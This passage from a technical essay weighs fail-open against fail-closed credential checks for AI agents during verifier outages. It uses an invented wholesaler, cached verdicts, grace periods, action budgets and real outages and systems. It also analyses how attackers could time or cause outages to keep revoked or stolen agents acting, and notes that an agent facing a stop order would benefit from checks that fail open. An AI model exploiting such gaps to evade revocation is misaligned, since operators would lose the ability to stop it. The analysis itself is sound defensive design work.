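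The two products failed in opposite directions, but Turnstile opened only after staff intervened, and only in part. Bots still failed the challenge and received no token, but Turnstile could no longer recognise a token that somebody had already used. Hartman and Desai acknowledge that an attacker could have exploited this, but they give no count of reused tokens.

A third product, Gateway, filters employees' web traffic for companies. It failed closed to keep traffic from bypassing customers' rules, so users of its proxy could not connect. After 77 minutes, its engineers began working to relax the rules that depended on a user's identity or a device's state. Google's engineers had bypassed their own check sooner.

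A written rule to fail closed may therefore last only the first hour of an outage. If the wholesaler refuses every agent and the verifier stays down all afternoon, somebody will propose letting the agents in. Deciding in advance who may approve that and which checks must stay on is safer. Turnstile handled its outage fairly well because its staff had prepared a switch that disabled one property of the check and kept the rest.

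Refusal also added traffic. Registration requests from customers' devices rose sharply during the outage, and the extra load disrupted Cloudflare's ordinary website delivery around São Paulo, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Raleigh, where some website visitors had delays or errors. The wholesaler's estimate of $24,000 an hour leaves out any such effect, though agents that retry as soon as they are refused could easily slow its service for human buyers.

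Cloudflare has an emergency override that disconnects WARP, its software for users' devices, but the override was also unavailable because it needed the same failed storage system as everything else. If an operator stores revocations alongside ordinary account data, an outage could likewise disable both the credential check and the means of stopping an agent.

### The case for admission

If misused agents are rare enough, admitting everyone is cheaper than refusing everyone. For the invented wholesaler, let m be the average number of misused agents at work during an hour's outage. Admission costs less than refusal if

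m × $28,800 < $24,000,

which means that m must be below 0.83. With 2,000 agents in total, that is fewer than one in 2,400. If half of the refused buyers come back later, refusal costs only $12,000, and the threshold falls to one in 4,800.

Some misused agents would also get in on a normal day, because nobody has noticed yet that their credentials were stolen. If those alone pushed m above the threshold, the wholesaler would do better to stop serving agents altogether, with or without an outage. An outage adds only the agents whose credentials somebody has revoked, or would have revoked in that hour, and any forgers the service cannot recognise because it lacks a key. For an ordinary shop in an ordinary hour, that number is probably close to zero, which is the strongest argument for failing open.

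It relies on an average, but misuse can come in clusters. A flaw in one supplier's software might let a thief take over 50 agents at once. At full speed, those agents would cost the wholesaler $1.44 million in an hour, as much as refusing every agent for 60 hours. The supplier would want to revoke all 50 credentials immediately, but a service that was failing open would not receive the revocations and would keep admitting the agents.

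Admitting agents when a verifier fails also keeps the fault from spreading to every service that relies on it. A service that fails closed cannot be more reliable than its verifier, which gives its owner a reason not to check credentials at all. A check that sometimes lapses may stop more bad agents overall than a stricter one that few services adopt.

A faulty bot-detection update took down much of Cloudflare's network in November 2025, and another change blocked 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes on 5 December. In its report on the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) blamed "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". It planned to change its defaults so that systems given a corrupt configuration file would return to a known good state or let traffic through without a bot score. It added that some services would "likely" let customers choose between failing open and failing closed in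 certain situations.

Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out the full plan, a programme called "Fail Small", and argued that the November failure need not have affected customers. If the software had fallen back on tested default settings, traffic would have kept flowing, and at worst the bot detection would have lost some fine-tuning. The traffic-handling software could also have let requests through with a passable classification when the bot-detection module crashed.

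In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished this work. Its systems now use the last good configuration wherever they can, which the company calls failing stale. Without one, each system fails open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare's engineers consider reduced service better than no service. The engineers chose to have bot detection fail open. The company has not adopted failing open as a general rule, although its December report used those words as a heading.

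Failing stale, or relying on the last saved data, is riskier for a revocation check than for bot detection. A week-old description of what bots look like is still mostly accurate, but a revocation list of that age omits every agent revoked since then.

Neither the December plan nor the 2026 announcement mentions the customers' choice again, which is a pity, because the two kinds of failure harm Cloudflare and its customers differently. When Cloudflare blocks traffic by mistake, thousands of websites go down and everybody knows Cloudflare is at fault, but when it lets unscored bots through, each website is harmed separately and may never learn the cause. A news site that uses bot scores as one hint among several would probably accept letting those bots in. The wholesaler, if it relied on the scores to keep out unwanted agents, might prefer to close its ordering interface for an hour.

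Failing closed also hampered Cloudflare's own repairs. In both the November and the December outage, its security systems kept staff from using tools they needed to fix the problem. The company has since built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026. A verifier needs a similar backup, because the people who revoke credentials must log in first, and a login system that fails closed could prevent them from revoking anything.

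Web browsers have failed open for much longer. If a browser asks whether a website's certificate is still good and gets no reply, it has traditionally loaded the page anyway. In 2012 Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared this check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who controls the victim's connection well enough to impersonate the site can also block the query.

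### The limits of accidental outages

The attacker Langley describes chooses when the check fails. The Google and Cloudflare outages were accidents, so they were unrelated to any misuse happening at the time. The wholesaler's threshold of one agent in 2,400 also assumes that outages and misuse are unrelated, so it stops being a useful guide once thieves can time their orders to an outage or cause one.

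The public record also favours admission because companies publish incident reports when customers notice that something has stopped, and refusals are easy to notice. Hartman and Desai could report that every identity-based login failed, but not what anyone did with a reused Turnstile token. If a check had failed open for the same two and a half hours without anyone noticing, there might have been no report.

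The two agent designs were tested only by their own developers, with simulated faults. None of the real outages involved an attempt to stop an AI agent. If an operator had revoked a dangerous agent's credential on the afternoon of 12 June 2025, services that failed closed would have refused the agent along with everyone else, as long as they rechecked the credential before the agent's next action. At services that failed open, the harm would have depended on how quickly the agent could act before the checks came back.

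## Cached verdicts, grace periods and action budgets

A service that refuses every agent or admits every agent during an outage ignores the results of earlier credential checks. The wholesale service can instead store the results it received before the link broke and reuse them. It then needs to limit either how old a stored result may be or how many orders an agent may place under it.

### Cache lifetimes

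Suppose the wholesaler uses each stored verdict for 60 minutes and then asks the verifier again. The refreshes fall evenly across the hour, so when an outage begins, some verdicts have a minute left and others almost an hour. The average is 30 minutes. In an outage of 180 minutes, the stored verdicts therefore cover

30 ÷ 180 = 16.7% of ordinary orders.

The agents would normally place 18,000 orders during the three-hour outage. If the service fails closed whenever a cached verdict expires, it is turning away half of its agents after 30 minutes and all of them after an hour. It accepts 3,000 orders and refuses the other 15,000, losing $60,000. The service still has to choose between failing open and failing closed for the remaining two hours.

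Caching also delays revocations. If an operator revokes an agent's credential just after a refresh, the wholesaler's stored answer remains "valid" for almost an hour. At 6 orders a minute, a misused agent can place 360 orders in that time, at a cost of $28,800. This can happen even when the verifier is working, because the service doesn't check again within the hour.

The 16.7% figure depends on the service refreshing every verdict on time, including those of idle agents. Many caches instead wait for the agent's next request. The average agent orders every 20 minutes, so its verdict would be usable for 60 minutes and then stay expired for about 20. At any moment a quarter of the agents would have no usable verdict, and coverage would drop to 12.5%. Waiting would reduce the verifier's load from 33 queries a minute to 25, compared with 100 if the service checked every order.

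Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, analysed the same trade-off for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. They defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over something for a limited time. During the lease, a computer may read its copy without asking the server, and the server may not change the file without the holder's approval. If the server cannot reach a holder, it waits for the lease to expire before changing the file.

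They tested the idea on file traffic recorded while one computer rebuilt a large program. With a 10-second lease, keeping copies up to date took only 10% as many messages as checking on every read. The server's total traffic fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of what it would have been with an unlimited lease. Longer leases saved little more and prolonged the wait whenever a computer failed.

In their model, the share of reads that need a check is 1 ÷ (1 + R × t), where R is the number of reads per minute and t is the length of the lease in minutes. The wholesaler's average agent places three orders during a 60-minute lease, so one order in four needs a check. A 24-hour lease would reduce that to one in 73 and save about 24 more queries a minute, but it would also let a revoked agent order for a whole day, at a cost of up to $691,200.

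Stored verdicts offer less protection than Gray and Cheriton's leases. In their system nobody reads an outdated file, because the server delays each change until every lease on the file has ended. A revocation takes effect at the verifier immediately, but services can keep using outdated verdicts until they expire. The expiry time still tells whoever revokes a credential when it will stop working everywhere. If every service drops its verdicts after 60 minutes and then fails closed, a credential revoked at noon is useless by 13:00, even at services that nobody can reach. This depends on accurate clocks, since a service whose clock runs slow will use a verdict for too long. Gray and Cheriton shortened each lease slightly to allow for message delays and clock errors.

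The Andrew file system let computers keep copies of files indefinitely and had the server notify them of changes. Because a notice could get lost, the computers also checked with the server for changes every ten minutes. A verifier could handle revocations the same way, relying on notices for speed and on regular checks to limit the damage when a notice is lost.

### Grace periods

A grace period lets a service keep using an expired verdict, but only after an attempt to refresh it has failed. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defines a rule of this kind for the web, called stale-if-error. In its example, a web page is fresh for 600 seconds, and a cache may use it for another 1,200 if the website returns an error. A cache that asks for a new copy after 900 seconds and gets a server error can show visitors the old page. After 1,800 seconds, it has to pass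 the error on.

The publisher of the page chooses both numbers. A verifier could likewise attach a maximum age to its answers, since it knows better than a shop how often revocations happen. The Web Bot Auth draft lets services keep stored keys when a fetch fails, but sets no maximum age for them.

Nottingham defined a second instruction, stale-while-revalidate, which lets a cache use an expired copy while it fetches a new one in the background, so website visitors don't have to wait. The wholesaler should not handle verdicts this way, because it would sometimes admit a revoked agent even while the verifier was working. Nottingham's requirement that old responses remain recognisable as old is more useful here. The wholesaler can mark every order it accepts during a grace period and check those agents first when the verifier is working again, ideally before the goods leave the warehouse.

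With a grace period of 120 minutes, the wholesaler can serve every agent that had a current verdict for the first two hours of the outage. The verdicts expire one by one during the third hour, so the average agent is covered for 150 of the 180 minutes, or 83.3%. The wholesaler refuses only 3,000 orders and loses $12,000, which is $48,000 less than without the grace period. However, an agent whose operator revoked its credential just after the last refresh can keep ordering for the full 180 minutes, placing 1,080 orders and costing the wholesaler $86,400.

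| Rule for the 180-minute outage | Ordinary orders accepted | Loss from refusals | Largest loss from one newly revoked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every order, fail closed | 0 | $72,000 | $0 |
| 60-minute verdicts, then fail closed | 3,000 | $60,000 | $28,800 |
| 60-minute verdicts and 120 minutes of grace, then fail closed | 15,000 | $12,000 | $86,400 |
| Fail open throughout | 18,000 | $0 | $86,400 |

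All the figures in the table are for the invented service. For the newly revoked agent, the grace period is as bad as failing open, because it lasts as long as the outage. In a longer outage, it would cap the loss at $86,400, while the loss from failing open would keep growing. The grace period also keeps out forgers and agents whose revocation arrived before the link broke. But it doesn't help an honest agent that the service has never checked, so the service must still choose between failing open and failing closed when that agent places its first order.

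Each minute of grace is a minute of failing open for agents with a recent "valid" verdict, so the break-even point is still 0.83 misused agents, but this group contains fewer misused agents. Suppose operators revoke one of the 2,000 credentials a week because of misuse. The service can miss that revocation only if it happens during the outage or in the hour before, a chance of 4 hours in 168, or 2.4%. The grace period would then add at most $57,600 × 2.4%, or about $1,400, to the expected loss, and it saves $48,000.

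That is a strong argument for grace periods as long as revocations are rare and unrelated to one another. If a supplier had to revoke 50 credentials at once during the outage, the same 120 minutes could add $2.88 million.

A stored approval can also become outdated without being revoked. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, describe a system in which several sessions of a coding agent edit the same files and wait for approval before each change. While one session's request to change a file was waiting, another session changed the same file with its own approval. The identity, file and permission for the first request were all in order, so the system released the older change, which overwrote the newer one. The researchers observed this in one live run. In separate controlled tests, they blocked all 160 conflicting changes by tying each approval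 to one version of the file.

Similarly, a manager may have approved 40 cases of fish at yesterday's price, and no status list would show that the price has since tripled. So a stored verdict about the agent's credential shouldn't count as approval of a particular order. The wholesaler can check its own prices and stock during an outage because it holds that information itself.

### Expiry dates and status lists

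The credential's issuer, rather than the relying service, can set the time limit. If agents carry credentials that last 60 minutes and the issuer is down for 180 minutes, the arithmetic is the same as for cached verdicts. On average, a credential has 30 minutes left when the outage begins, so 16.7% of ordinary orders get through during the outage. The wholesaler could accept recently expired credentials, but it would then be adding its own grace period, which the issuer might not have agreed to.

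A status list covers all the credentials that one issuer has put on it. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft dated June 2026, specifies such a list. Each credential contains the list's web address and a position on the list, where the service finds a value such as valid, invalid or suspended. With one download, the wholesaler can check agents it has never dealt with, which it cannot do with stored verdicts about individual agents. An issuer can also publish the addresses of all its lists so that services can download the lists in advance.

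The list has three time values. The first is when the issuer signed it. The second, called "ttl" for time to live, is how long a service should keep its copy before fetching a new one. The third is an expiry date, after which the list is no longer valid. The issuer may leave out the expiry date, in which case the service can set its own limit on how long after signing it accepts the list.

The time between the second limit and the third works as a grace period chosen by the issuer, although the draft doesn't use that term. In the draft's sample list, the refresh time is 12 hours and the expiry date is 7,000 days after signing. The sample only illustrates the format, but a developer who copied its values and checked only the expiry date could use the same list for about 19 years.

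The draft's default is close to failing closed. If any check of the list fails, the service can't draw a conclusion about the credential and "should" reject it, though in these standards "should" permits exceptions for good reason. When a list is due for a refresh but hasn't expired, the draft tells the service to fetch a new copy but doesn't explain what to do if the fetch fails. It seems services are meant to keep using the old copy until it expires, because otherwise the expiry date would serve little purpose.

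### Limits on actions

All of these limits are measured in time, but the harm a misused agent does in that time depends on how fast it acts. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* proposes limiting the number of actions instead. Its only author, Vladyslav Parakhin, is a data engineer at Okta, which sells login and identity services.

Parakhin calculates that an agent performing v operations a second can perform v × T unauthorised operations if services accept its credential for T seconds after a revocation. With a credential lifetime of 60 seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, a program that makes 100 a second can make 6,000, and one that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Lifetimes that were tolerable for people may therefore be far too long for software.

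With an action budget, the maximum number of unauthorised operations does not depend on the agent's speed. The verifier issues each credential with permission for n operations, after which the agent must obtain a fresh one. If somebody revokes the credential after the agent has used k operations, the agent can perform the remaining n − k before it has to return to the verifier, which refuses to renew it. The number of unauthorised operations can therefore never exceed n, though a faster agent reaches that limit sooner.

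Parakhin compared the budget with three other methods in a simulation. The simulated sales agent performed 100 operations per tick (an abstract unit of time) and lost its authority at the start.

| Method | Setting in the simulation | Largest possible number of unauthorised operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 60 ticks | speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Checks on use, at intervals | every 23 ticks | speed × (message delay + interval) | 2,400 |
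| Immediate notice of revocation | delay of 5 ticks | speed × message delay | 500 |
| Action budget | 50 operations | budget | 50 |

The budget allowed 120 times fewer operations than the lease, but that ratio depends on the settings. A lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations, and a budget of 6,000 would have allowed as many as the 60-tick lease.

Parakhin reports that every result matches its formula exactly. One match is doubtful, because the scenario lists a message delay of 5 ticks, which would give 2,800 operations for checks on use. Parakhin gets 2,400 by using a delay of one tick in that row. Repeating the run ten times adds no evidence, because nothing in this scenario varied at random and all ten runs had to give the same answer. The runs confirm that the program follows the formulas, but not that a real verifier and real agents would behave that way.

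The budget did less well in a simulated bank, where ten agents passed authority down a chain and each acted on about half of the ticks. It allowed 32.3 unauthorised operations on average, compared with 29.9 for the lease and 14.9 for immediate notice. This is consistent with the formulas, since at one operation every two ticks a budget of 60 lasts 120 ticks, the same as the lease. The timing probably also favoured the lease, which seems to have expired only 20 ticks after the revocation.

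In a third scenario, five agents began to misbehave and the verifier revoked their credentials automatically. The budget allowed 16 operations and the lease allowed 2,951, about 184 times as many. But the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no lease could expire before the end. Checking every 10 ticks allowed 10.8 operations, fewer than the budget. At most, the three scenarios support the claim that a budget reliably limits the damage from a fast agent, not that it is generally the best method.

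Parakhin's ceiling applies to each permission separately. An agent with one budget for placing orders, another for changing delivery addresses and a third for refunds can use up all three. Helper agents with their own permissions add further budgets. The ceiling also counts operations regardless of their effects, so an attacker can save the budget for the most harmful ones, as Parakhin acknowledges. An agent can also retain customer records it read before its credential was revoked.

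Smaller budgets mean more work for the verifier. The agent needs a fresh check for 2% of its operations with a budget of 50, and for 10% with a budget of 10.

According to the paper, a budget holds even when an agent cannot reach the verifier, which makes it attractive for outages. But the paper gives no rule for an agent that has spent its budget while the verifier is still down, and none of the simulated scenarios includes such an outage. An agent that cannot get a fresh credential presumably has to stop, so the system fails closed. A service that granted new budgets without a check would be failing open one budget at a time. At the wholesaler, a misused agent would use up each new budget of 20 orders in 3 minutes and 20 seconds and continue at full speed.

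### A budget of 20 orders

Parakhin advises against time-limited credentials for agents that perform more than about ten operations a second. The wholesaler's agents are nowhere near that fast, since even a misused one places only 6 orders a minute. A budget still suits the wholesaler because its misused agents are so much faster than its honest ones. Twenty orders last an average legitimate agent 400 minutes, more than twice the length of the outage. A misused agent at full speed can cost the service no more than

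20 orders × $80 = $1,600,

compared with $86,400 under the grace period alone. If a thief controls 50 agents, the total comes to $80,000. The limit helps on ordinary days as well. A misused agent with an hour-old verdict would face a new check after 20 orders instead of 360.

The wholesaler has to count the orders, because it can't trust a misused agent to count its own. If the wholesaler runs several servers, they must share one count, or an agent could place 20 orders at each.

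The timing of budget renewals also matters. If the service renews a budget only when the last order is used, agents will enter the outage with between 1 and 20 orders left, and an honest agent with two left must stop after about 40 minutes. Even if every agent ordered exactly every 20 minutes, only about 80% of the orders in the outage would get through. Renewing the budget at each hourly refresh largely solves this, because the average agent would then begin the outage with 18 or 19 orders left and need only nine.

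If orders arrive at random, only about one average agent in 2,300 would place more than 20 in three hours. The wholesaler's main difficulty would be customers who always order a lot. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 agents work for restaurant chains and each places one order a minute. Together they place a fifth of all orders, and each uses up its budget in 20 minutes. Over the rest of the outage, the service would refuse 3,200 of their orders and lose $12,800, slightly more than it lost from all its refusals under the grace period.

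It could give these agents a budget of 200 orders, but then the loss from a stolen agent could reach $16,000, and thieves would have more reason to target them. A budget measured in money would partly help. A chain's routine orders of milk and vegetables would use little of it, while an order for $5,000 of wine might need a separate check. The service could also let an employee approve 20 more orders after phoning the buyer. For all 20 chains, that would take about one call a minute, far less work than approving every order separately.

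A budget does little to stop a thief who places orders slowly. An agent that orders every 20 minutes looks like any other customer and places nine orders during the outage, at a cost of $720. That loss is small for one outage, but it would grow over several days. The service therefore needs a time limit too, and should stop accepting orders when the agent reaches either limit.

An ordinary rate limit of 20 orders an hour would slow a misused agent down but still allow 60 orders in a three-hour outage, and more in a longer one. Once an agent has used up its action budget, it cannot continue until somebody checks its credential again.

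### Why "revoked" should outlast "valid"

Many caches discard all stored answers after the same time, which is dangerous for credentials. Suppose the wholesaler stored a "revoked" verdict shortly before the outage, discards it after an hour and fails open for agents without a verdict. The agent it had correctly blocked is now treated as unknown and regains access. In the remaining two hours of the outage, that agent can place 720 orders, at a cost of $57,600.

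A cached "valid" verdict becomes less reliable the longer an outage lasts, but a "revoked" one stays almost as reliable, because an operator who wants an agent to work again normally issues a new credential instead of restoring the old one.

The costs support the same conclusion. The wholesaler's threshold of one misused agent in 2,400 also applies to a single agent, and a revoked agent's chance of being misused is far above it. Even if nine in ten revocations are routine, for example because a customer has changed suppliers, that chance is still one in ten.

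By the same rule, the chance of misuse for an agent with a "valid" verdict starts well below one in 2,400 and slowly rises toward it. At the invented rate of one misuse a week among 2,000 agents, it would take about 140 hours, or nearly six days, to get there. That figure depends on the same optimistic assumption as the average cost of the grace period, so a careful service would stop relying on the verdict much earlier. There is no corresponding point at which the service should discard a "revoked" verdict.

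The wholesaler can keep each revocation until the credential expires, after which the expiry check will reject it. It should store revocations apart from ordinary cached answers, so that software clearing out old entries to save space doesn't remove them. Looker defines suspension as usually temporary, so the issuer may well have lifted a suspension during the outage. The service should still refuse an agent whose credential was suspended, but recheck the credential early once the verifier is back.

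If revocations stay in force during an outage, mistaken ones do too. If an operator revokes the wrong agent and corrects the error ten minutes into the outage, the correction can't reach the wholesaler, and the customer has to telephone its orders until the link returns. For an average agent, the loss is $36 in three hours. A mistake that revoked thousands of agents would be much more serious. Ratify's *Revocation*, the documentation of a system for agent credentials, explains that Ratify has no command to revoke everything a person has issued because one slip could stop 10,000 customers' agents. A person who wants to revoke them all has to revoke each credential separately.

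### Settings in real systems

Ratify documents how long a service may rely on an outdated revocation list. A service that handles API requests should refresh its list every 60 seconds. If a refresh fails, it may keep using the old list and record the check as degraded. Once the list is more than 300 seconds old, the service must refuse the agent and report that revocation information is unavailable. For calls handled by a voice system, the refresh interval is 30 seconds and the maximum age is 120 seconds. For robots and other devices that may lose their connection, the interval is 5 minutes and the maximum age is an hour.

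At the wholesaler, the 60- and 300-second limits would cap the loss from one revoked agent at 30 orders, or $2,400, but would give almost no protection from a long outage. On average, an old list would remain usable for another four and a half minutes, which covers 2.5% of the orders in a three-hour outage. These settings suit a network with frequent brief faults. Passing authority from agent to agent increases the risk of refusal, because the service needs a current list from every issuer in the chain.

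Clawdentity's *Revocation Model* describes a similar project that leaves more to the operator. Services refresh a signed list every 300 seconds by default, and the operator decides whether to admit or refuse agents when the list is outdated. If the operator chooses to admit them, the list has no maximum age, so a service could still rely on one from last week. In a three-hour outage, a Ratify service would refuse an agent after five minutes, while a Clawdentity service might never refuse the same agent.

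The largest system of this kind, the backup for Microsoft Entra, checks people more than agents. Entra, formerly Azure Active Directory, manages logins for companies and other organisations. Abdo describes the backup, in place since 2021, in *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service*. After each successful login, it stores a record of the user, device, application and resource for up to three days. When the main login service fails, the backup takes over and lets the user continue if it finds an exact match with a stored record.

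A user without such a record has to wait for the main service, as does anyone trying to log in from a new device. According to Abdo, 93% of requests concern recently granted access. The share is so high because most people use the same applications on the same device every day. The wholesaler's agents probably do too, but a service whose visitors are mostly new would benefit much less. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the backup runs on separate equipment and network connections, and always handles a small share of logins so that Microsoft can see whether it works.

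Entra treats evidence for and against a user differently, much as the wholesaler should. A successful login counts for up to three days. But the backup refuses a user if an administrator has disabled the account or withdrawn access, or if the system has detected a high risk. Abdo states that such a user can get back in only after the main service has recovered. The backup monitors these events continuously, so it can act on one that occurs just before an outage. Three days is therefore less risky for Entra than it would be for the wholesaler, where a misused agent whose revocation went unnoticed could cost more than $2 million in that time.

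An access rule may depend on a user's role, group or country, or on an assessment of risk, none of which the backup can look up during an outage. Under a setting called resilience defaults, which Microsoft switches on for every rule, the backup treats these facts as unchanged since the start of the session. Someone who lost an administrator role after the session began may therefore keep its privileges. A company can switch the setting off for a sensitive rule, and the backup then refuses access if it cannot check the facts.

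Strict rules can block more people than intended. In Microsoft's example, a rule applies only to administrators, but if the company has switched off the resilience defaults, the backup can't tell who is an administrator and blocks everyone from that application. Microsoft advises companies to apply strict rules to named users instead of groups or roles. For the wholesaler, a rule such as "fail closed for high-risk agents" would have the same flaw if only the verifier could identify which agents were high-risk.

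Microsoft says the backup covers programs whose identities Microsoft manages, but not those that a company has registered itself as "service principals". An AI agent registered this way would lose access during an outage while human users kept working. The backup also doesn't recheck whether certificates have been revoked, and relies on the result from when it last saved the session. Microsoft therefore tells administrators to revoke the session itself instead of waiting for the certificate list. Its guides don't explain whether an administrator can still do that after the main service has failed.

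The guides also disagree about whether the backup works for companies that require users to log in again at set intervals. One Microsoft guide says this requirement doesn't work with the backup and makes access less resilient. Another says the backup extends sessions regardless, so a user who must normally log in every hour can keep working without doing so. A company that relies on the hourly login to limit the damage from a stolen session needs to know which guide is right. It can't easily find out, because Microsoft tests the backup every month on a varying selection of customers and offers no way for a company to run its own test.

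## How the choice changes what attackers gain from an outage

The estimates for cached verdicts and action budgets assumed that outages were accidents, unrelated to what any agent was doing. But people can also cause outages deliberately, usually through a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with so much traffic that it cannot answer genuine requests. An attacker can do this to a verifier without breaking in or forging anything. What the attacker gains depends on the rule that each service relying on the verifier applies during an outage.

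### Who gains from each default

Someone who steals a restaurant's credential can use it until the restaurant notices and revokes it. If the verifier is down by then and the wholesale service fails open, the thief can keep ordering until the verifier returns. If the service fails closed, it refuses the thief along with everyone else, so the thief gains nothing from the outage.

An extortionist gains more when services fail closed. Refusing every agent costs the hypothetical wholesaler $24,000 an hour. If a thousand similar services depended on the same verifier and all failed closed, together they would lose $24 million an hour, and an attacker could demand a large sum to end the outage. If they failed open, ordinary orders would continue and the threat would be much weaker.

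| Attacker | Aim | Gain if services fail open | Gain if services fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen credential | To keep ordering after the owner revokes it | Orders that cost the wholesaler $28,800 an hour for each agent | None |
| Former contractor with a revoked credential | To get back in | Access, unless the service has stored the revocation | None |
| Forger with an invented key | To pass as a customer's agent | Entry as an unverified agent | None |
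| Extortionist | Payment for ending the attack | Little, because orders continue | A threat worth $24,000 an hour at the wholesaler alone |
| Rival wholesaler | New customers | None | Some of the 6,000 orders an hour that the wholesaler turns away |
| Saboteur | Visible disruption | Little that the public would notice | Agents stop at every dependent service at once |

An agent facing a stop order would itself be among those who gain when services fail open.

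The dollar figures are the wholesaler's losses, and a thief probably gains less because stolen goods sell below their normal price. An extortionist or saboteur only has to keep the verifier down, whereas a thief also needs a credential. Failing closed therefore exposes a service to more attackers, but the few who can exploit failing open may do far more damage in the same time.

Among services that share a verifier, some may fail open and others fail closed. A single outage can then let a thief into the services that fail open and stop the ones that fail closed, as a saboteur would want.

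### The break-even number of misused agents

Refusing everyone costs the wholesaler $400 a minute and each misused agent costs it $480, so, as before, admitting everyone is cheaper only if

expected number of misused agents active during the outage < $400 ÷ $480 = 0.83.

The length of the outage cancels out of the formula. But the number of misused agents in the formula has to be the number active while the verifier is down, which may be very different from the number on an average day.

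For an accidental outage, 0.01 is a reasonable figure. It roughly matches the caching example, where operators revoke one credential out of 2,000 each week because of misuse. At that rate, an average of 3 ÷ 168 = 0.018 of these revocations fall within a three-hour outage, and each affected agent is active for about half of the outage. Admitting agents then clearly has a lower expected loss than refusing them.

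A thief who causes the outage can choose when it starts. Suppose the thief first uses a flaw in one supplier's software to collect 20 credentials, and only then attacks the verifier. The number of misused agents is then 20, or 24 times the threshold, even though the verifier has been as reliable as before.

The wholesaler doesn't know in advance which kind of outage it will face. If p is the share of outages that a thief has timed in this way, the expected number of misused agents is

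20 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p).

This stays below 0.83 only if p is below 4.1%, or about one outage in 24.

The wholesaler cannot establish from past outages that p is that low. To rule out a share of 4.1% with 95% confidence, it would have to observe 72 outages in a row without a timed one, which would take 12 years at six outages a year. Even then, if the service had refused agents in all 72 outages, thieves would have had no reason to cause one, so the wholesaler could not infer what they would do once the service started to admit agents.

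### Four policies in an accidental and a timed outage

The next table compares four policies for the wholesaler during a 180-minute outage. Each figure is the profit lost on refused orders plus the harm from misused agents.

| Policy | Accidental outage, 0.01 misused agents | Timed outage, 20 misused agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Fail open | $864 | $1,728,000 |
| 60-minute verdicts and 120 minutes of grace | about $12,900 | $1,740,000 |
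| The same, with a budget of 20 orders | about $12,000 | $44,000 |

In a timed outage, the grace period alone is slightly worse than failing open, because the thief's agents keep ordering for the full three hours and the service still refuses $12,000 in legitimate orders in the third hour. The budget reduces the harm per stolen agent from $86,400 to $1,600, so 20 stolen agents cost $32,000.

These results depend on several assumptions. The thief's agents all hold fresh "valid" verdicts and full budgets when the outage begins, and they order at full speed. The wholesaler grants no new budgets until the verifier is back. Refused buyers do not return later, and trade runs at its ordinary rate. The table's misuse figures also include some misuse that would have happened without the outage, before the owners noticed the thefts.

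The assumption about fresh verdicts matters most for the grace period. If the stolen agents' verdicts were of mixed ages, like everyone else's, they would last 150 minutes on average, and the loss under the grace period alone would fall to $1,452,000. If the 20 revocations had reached the wholesaler before the attack, it would refuse those agents from the start and lose only the $12,000, with or without a budget. A service that failed open and ignored its stored revocations would still lose $1,728,000. Thieves therefore have good reason to attack the verifier before the owners notice the theft.

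The grace period with a budget is the cheapest of the four policies when the expected number of misused agents is between 0.14 and about 37, so the result does not depend heavily on the choice of 20 agents. Failing open is cheapest below that range, and the wholesaler should refuse everyone above it. The grace period without a budget is never the cheapest.

In an accidental outage, the policy with a budget costs about $11,000 more than failing open, but in an outage timed by an attacker, it saves almost $1.7 million. The budget is worth the extra cost if attackers time at least one outage in about 150.

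The wholesaler's largest customers would raise that cost. If 20 restaurant chains place a fifth of all orders, as in the earlier example, they soon use up their budgets. The service then refuses $22,400 worth of honest orders instead of $12,000, and a timed outage costs $54,400.

An attacker can also choose how long the outage lasts. Under the policy with a budget, a thief whose agents order at full speed has spent every budget after 3 minutes and 20 seconds and gains nothing from a longer outage. A saboteur has to keep the verifier down for two hours before the service starts to refuse agents that had a current verdict. A saboteur who can keep it down for 24 hours still succeeds, because refusals would cost the wholesaler $516,000 with the grace period, compared with $576,000 without it.

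Failing closed could also cost more than $72,000, because an attacker who wants refusals will pick a busy day. If trade were twice as heavy as usual, three hours of refusal would cost $144,000.

### Attacks on checks that fail open

An intrusion detector examines a copy of a network's traffic for signs of a break-in, so the network keeps running if the detector crashes. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, concluded that every such detector fails open. An attacker who disables it can then attack the rest of the network as if the detector did not exist. They expected a clever intruder to attack the detector first, either to shut it down or to make it raise false alarms that distract the staff. They thought a good firewall, by contrast, should cut off the network when it crashes.

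Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular detectors and found all four vulnerable to every type of attack they tried. Those products are long obsolete, but the argument about incentives applies to any check that attackers can switch off from outside. Adam Langley made the same argument against browsers that load a page when they cannot check its certificate. The argument is a prediction about what intruders will do, without data on how often they have done it.

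Researchers have measured this weakness in more detail in internet routing. The internet's networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. A network can falsely announce another's addresses and so receive traffic meant for it. To prevent this, address owners publish signed statements naming the network that may announce their addresses. Other networks download these statements from public repositories and use them to classify each announcement as valid, invalid or unknown. If a download fails and the stored copies expire, the announcements they covered become unknown, and networks accept them. The designers chose this rule so that a broken repository would not cut off part of the internet.

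*Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit this rule by preventing the downloads, which removes the protection against false announcements. It found that at least 47% of the repositories were vulnerable to one version of the attack. Those repositories held the statements for about 60% of the protected addresses in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system, or 20.4% of all assigned IPv4 addresses. A malicious repository could also exploit every download program then in use.

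These percentages show how much was exposed, but they overstate how easy the attack was. Hlavacek and colleagues considered it highly practical for only 3.1% of the protected IPv4 addresses. They also ran their attacks against systems they had set up for the purpose, so the study shows what attackers could do but does not establish whether anyone has done it.

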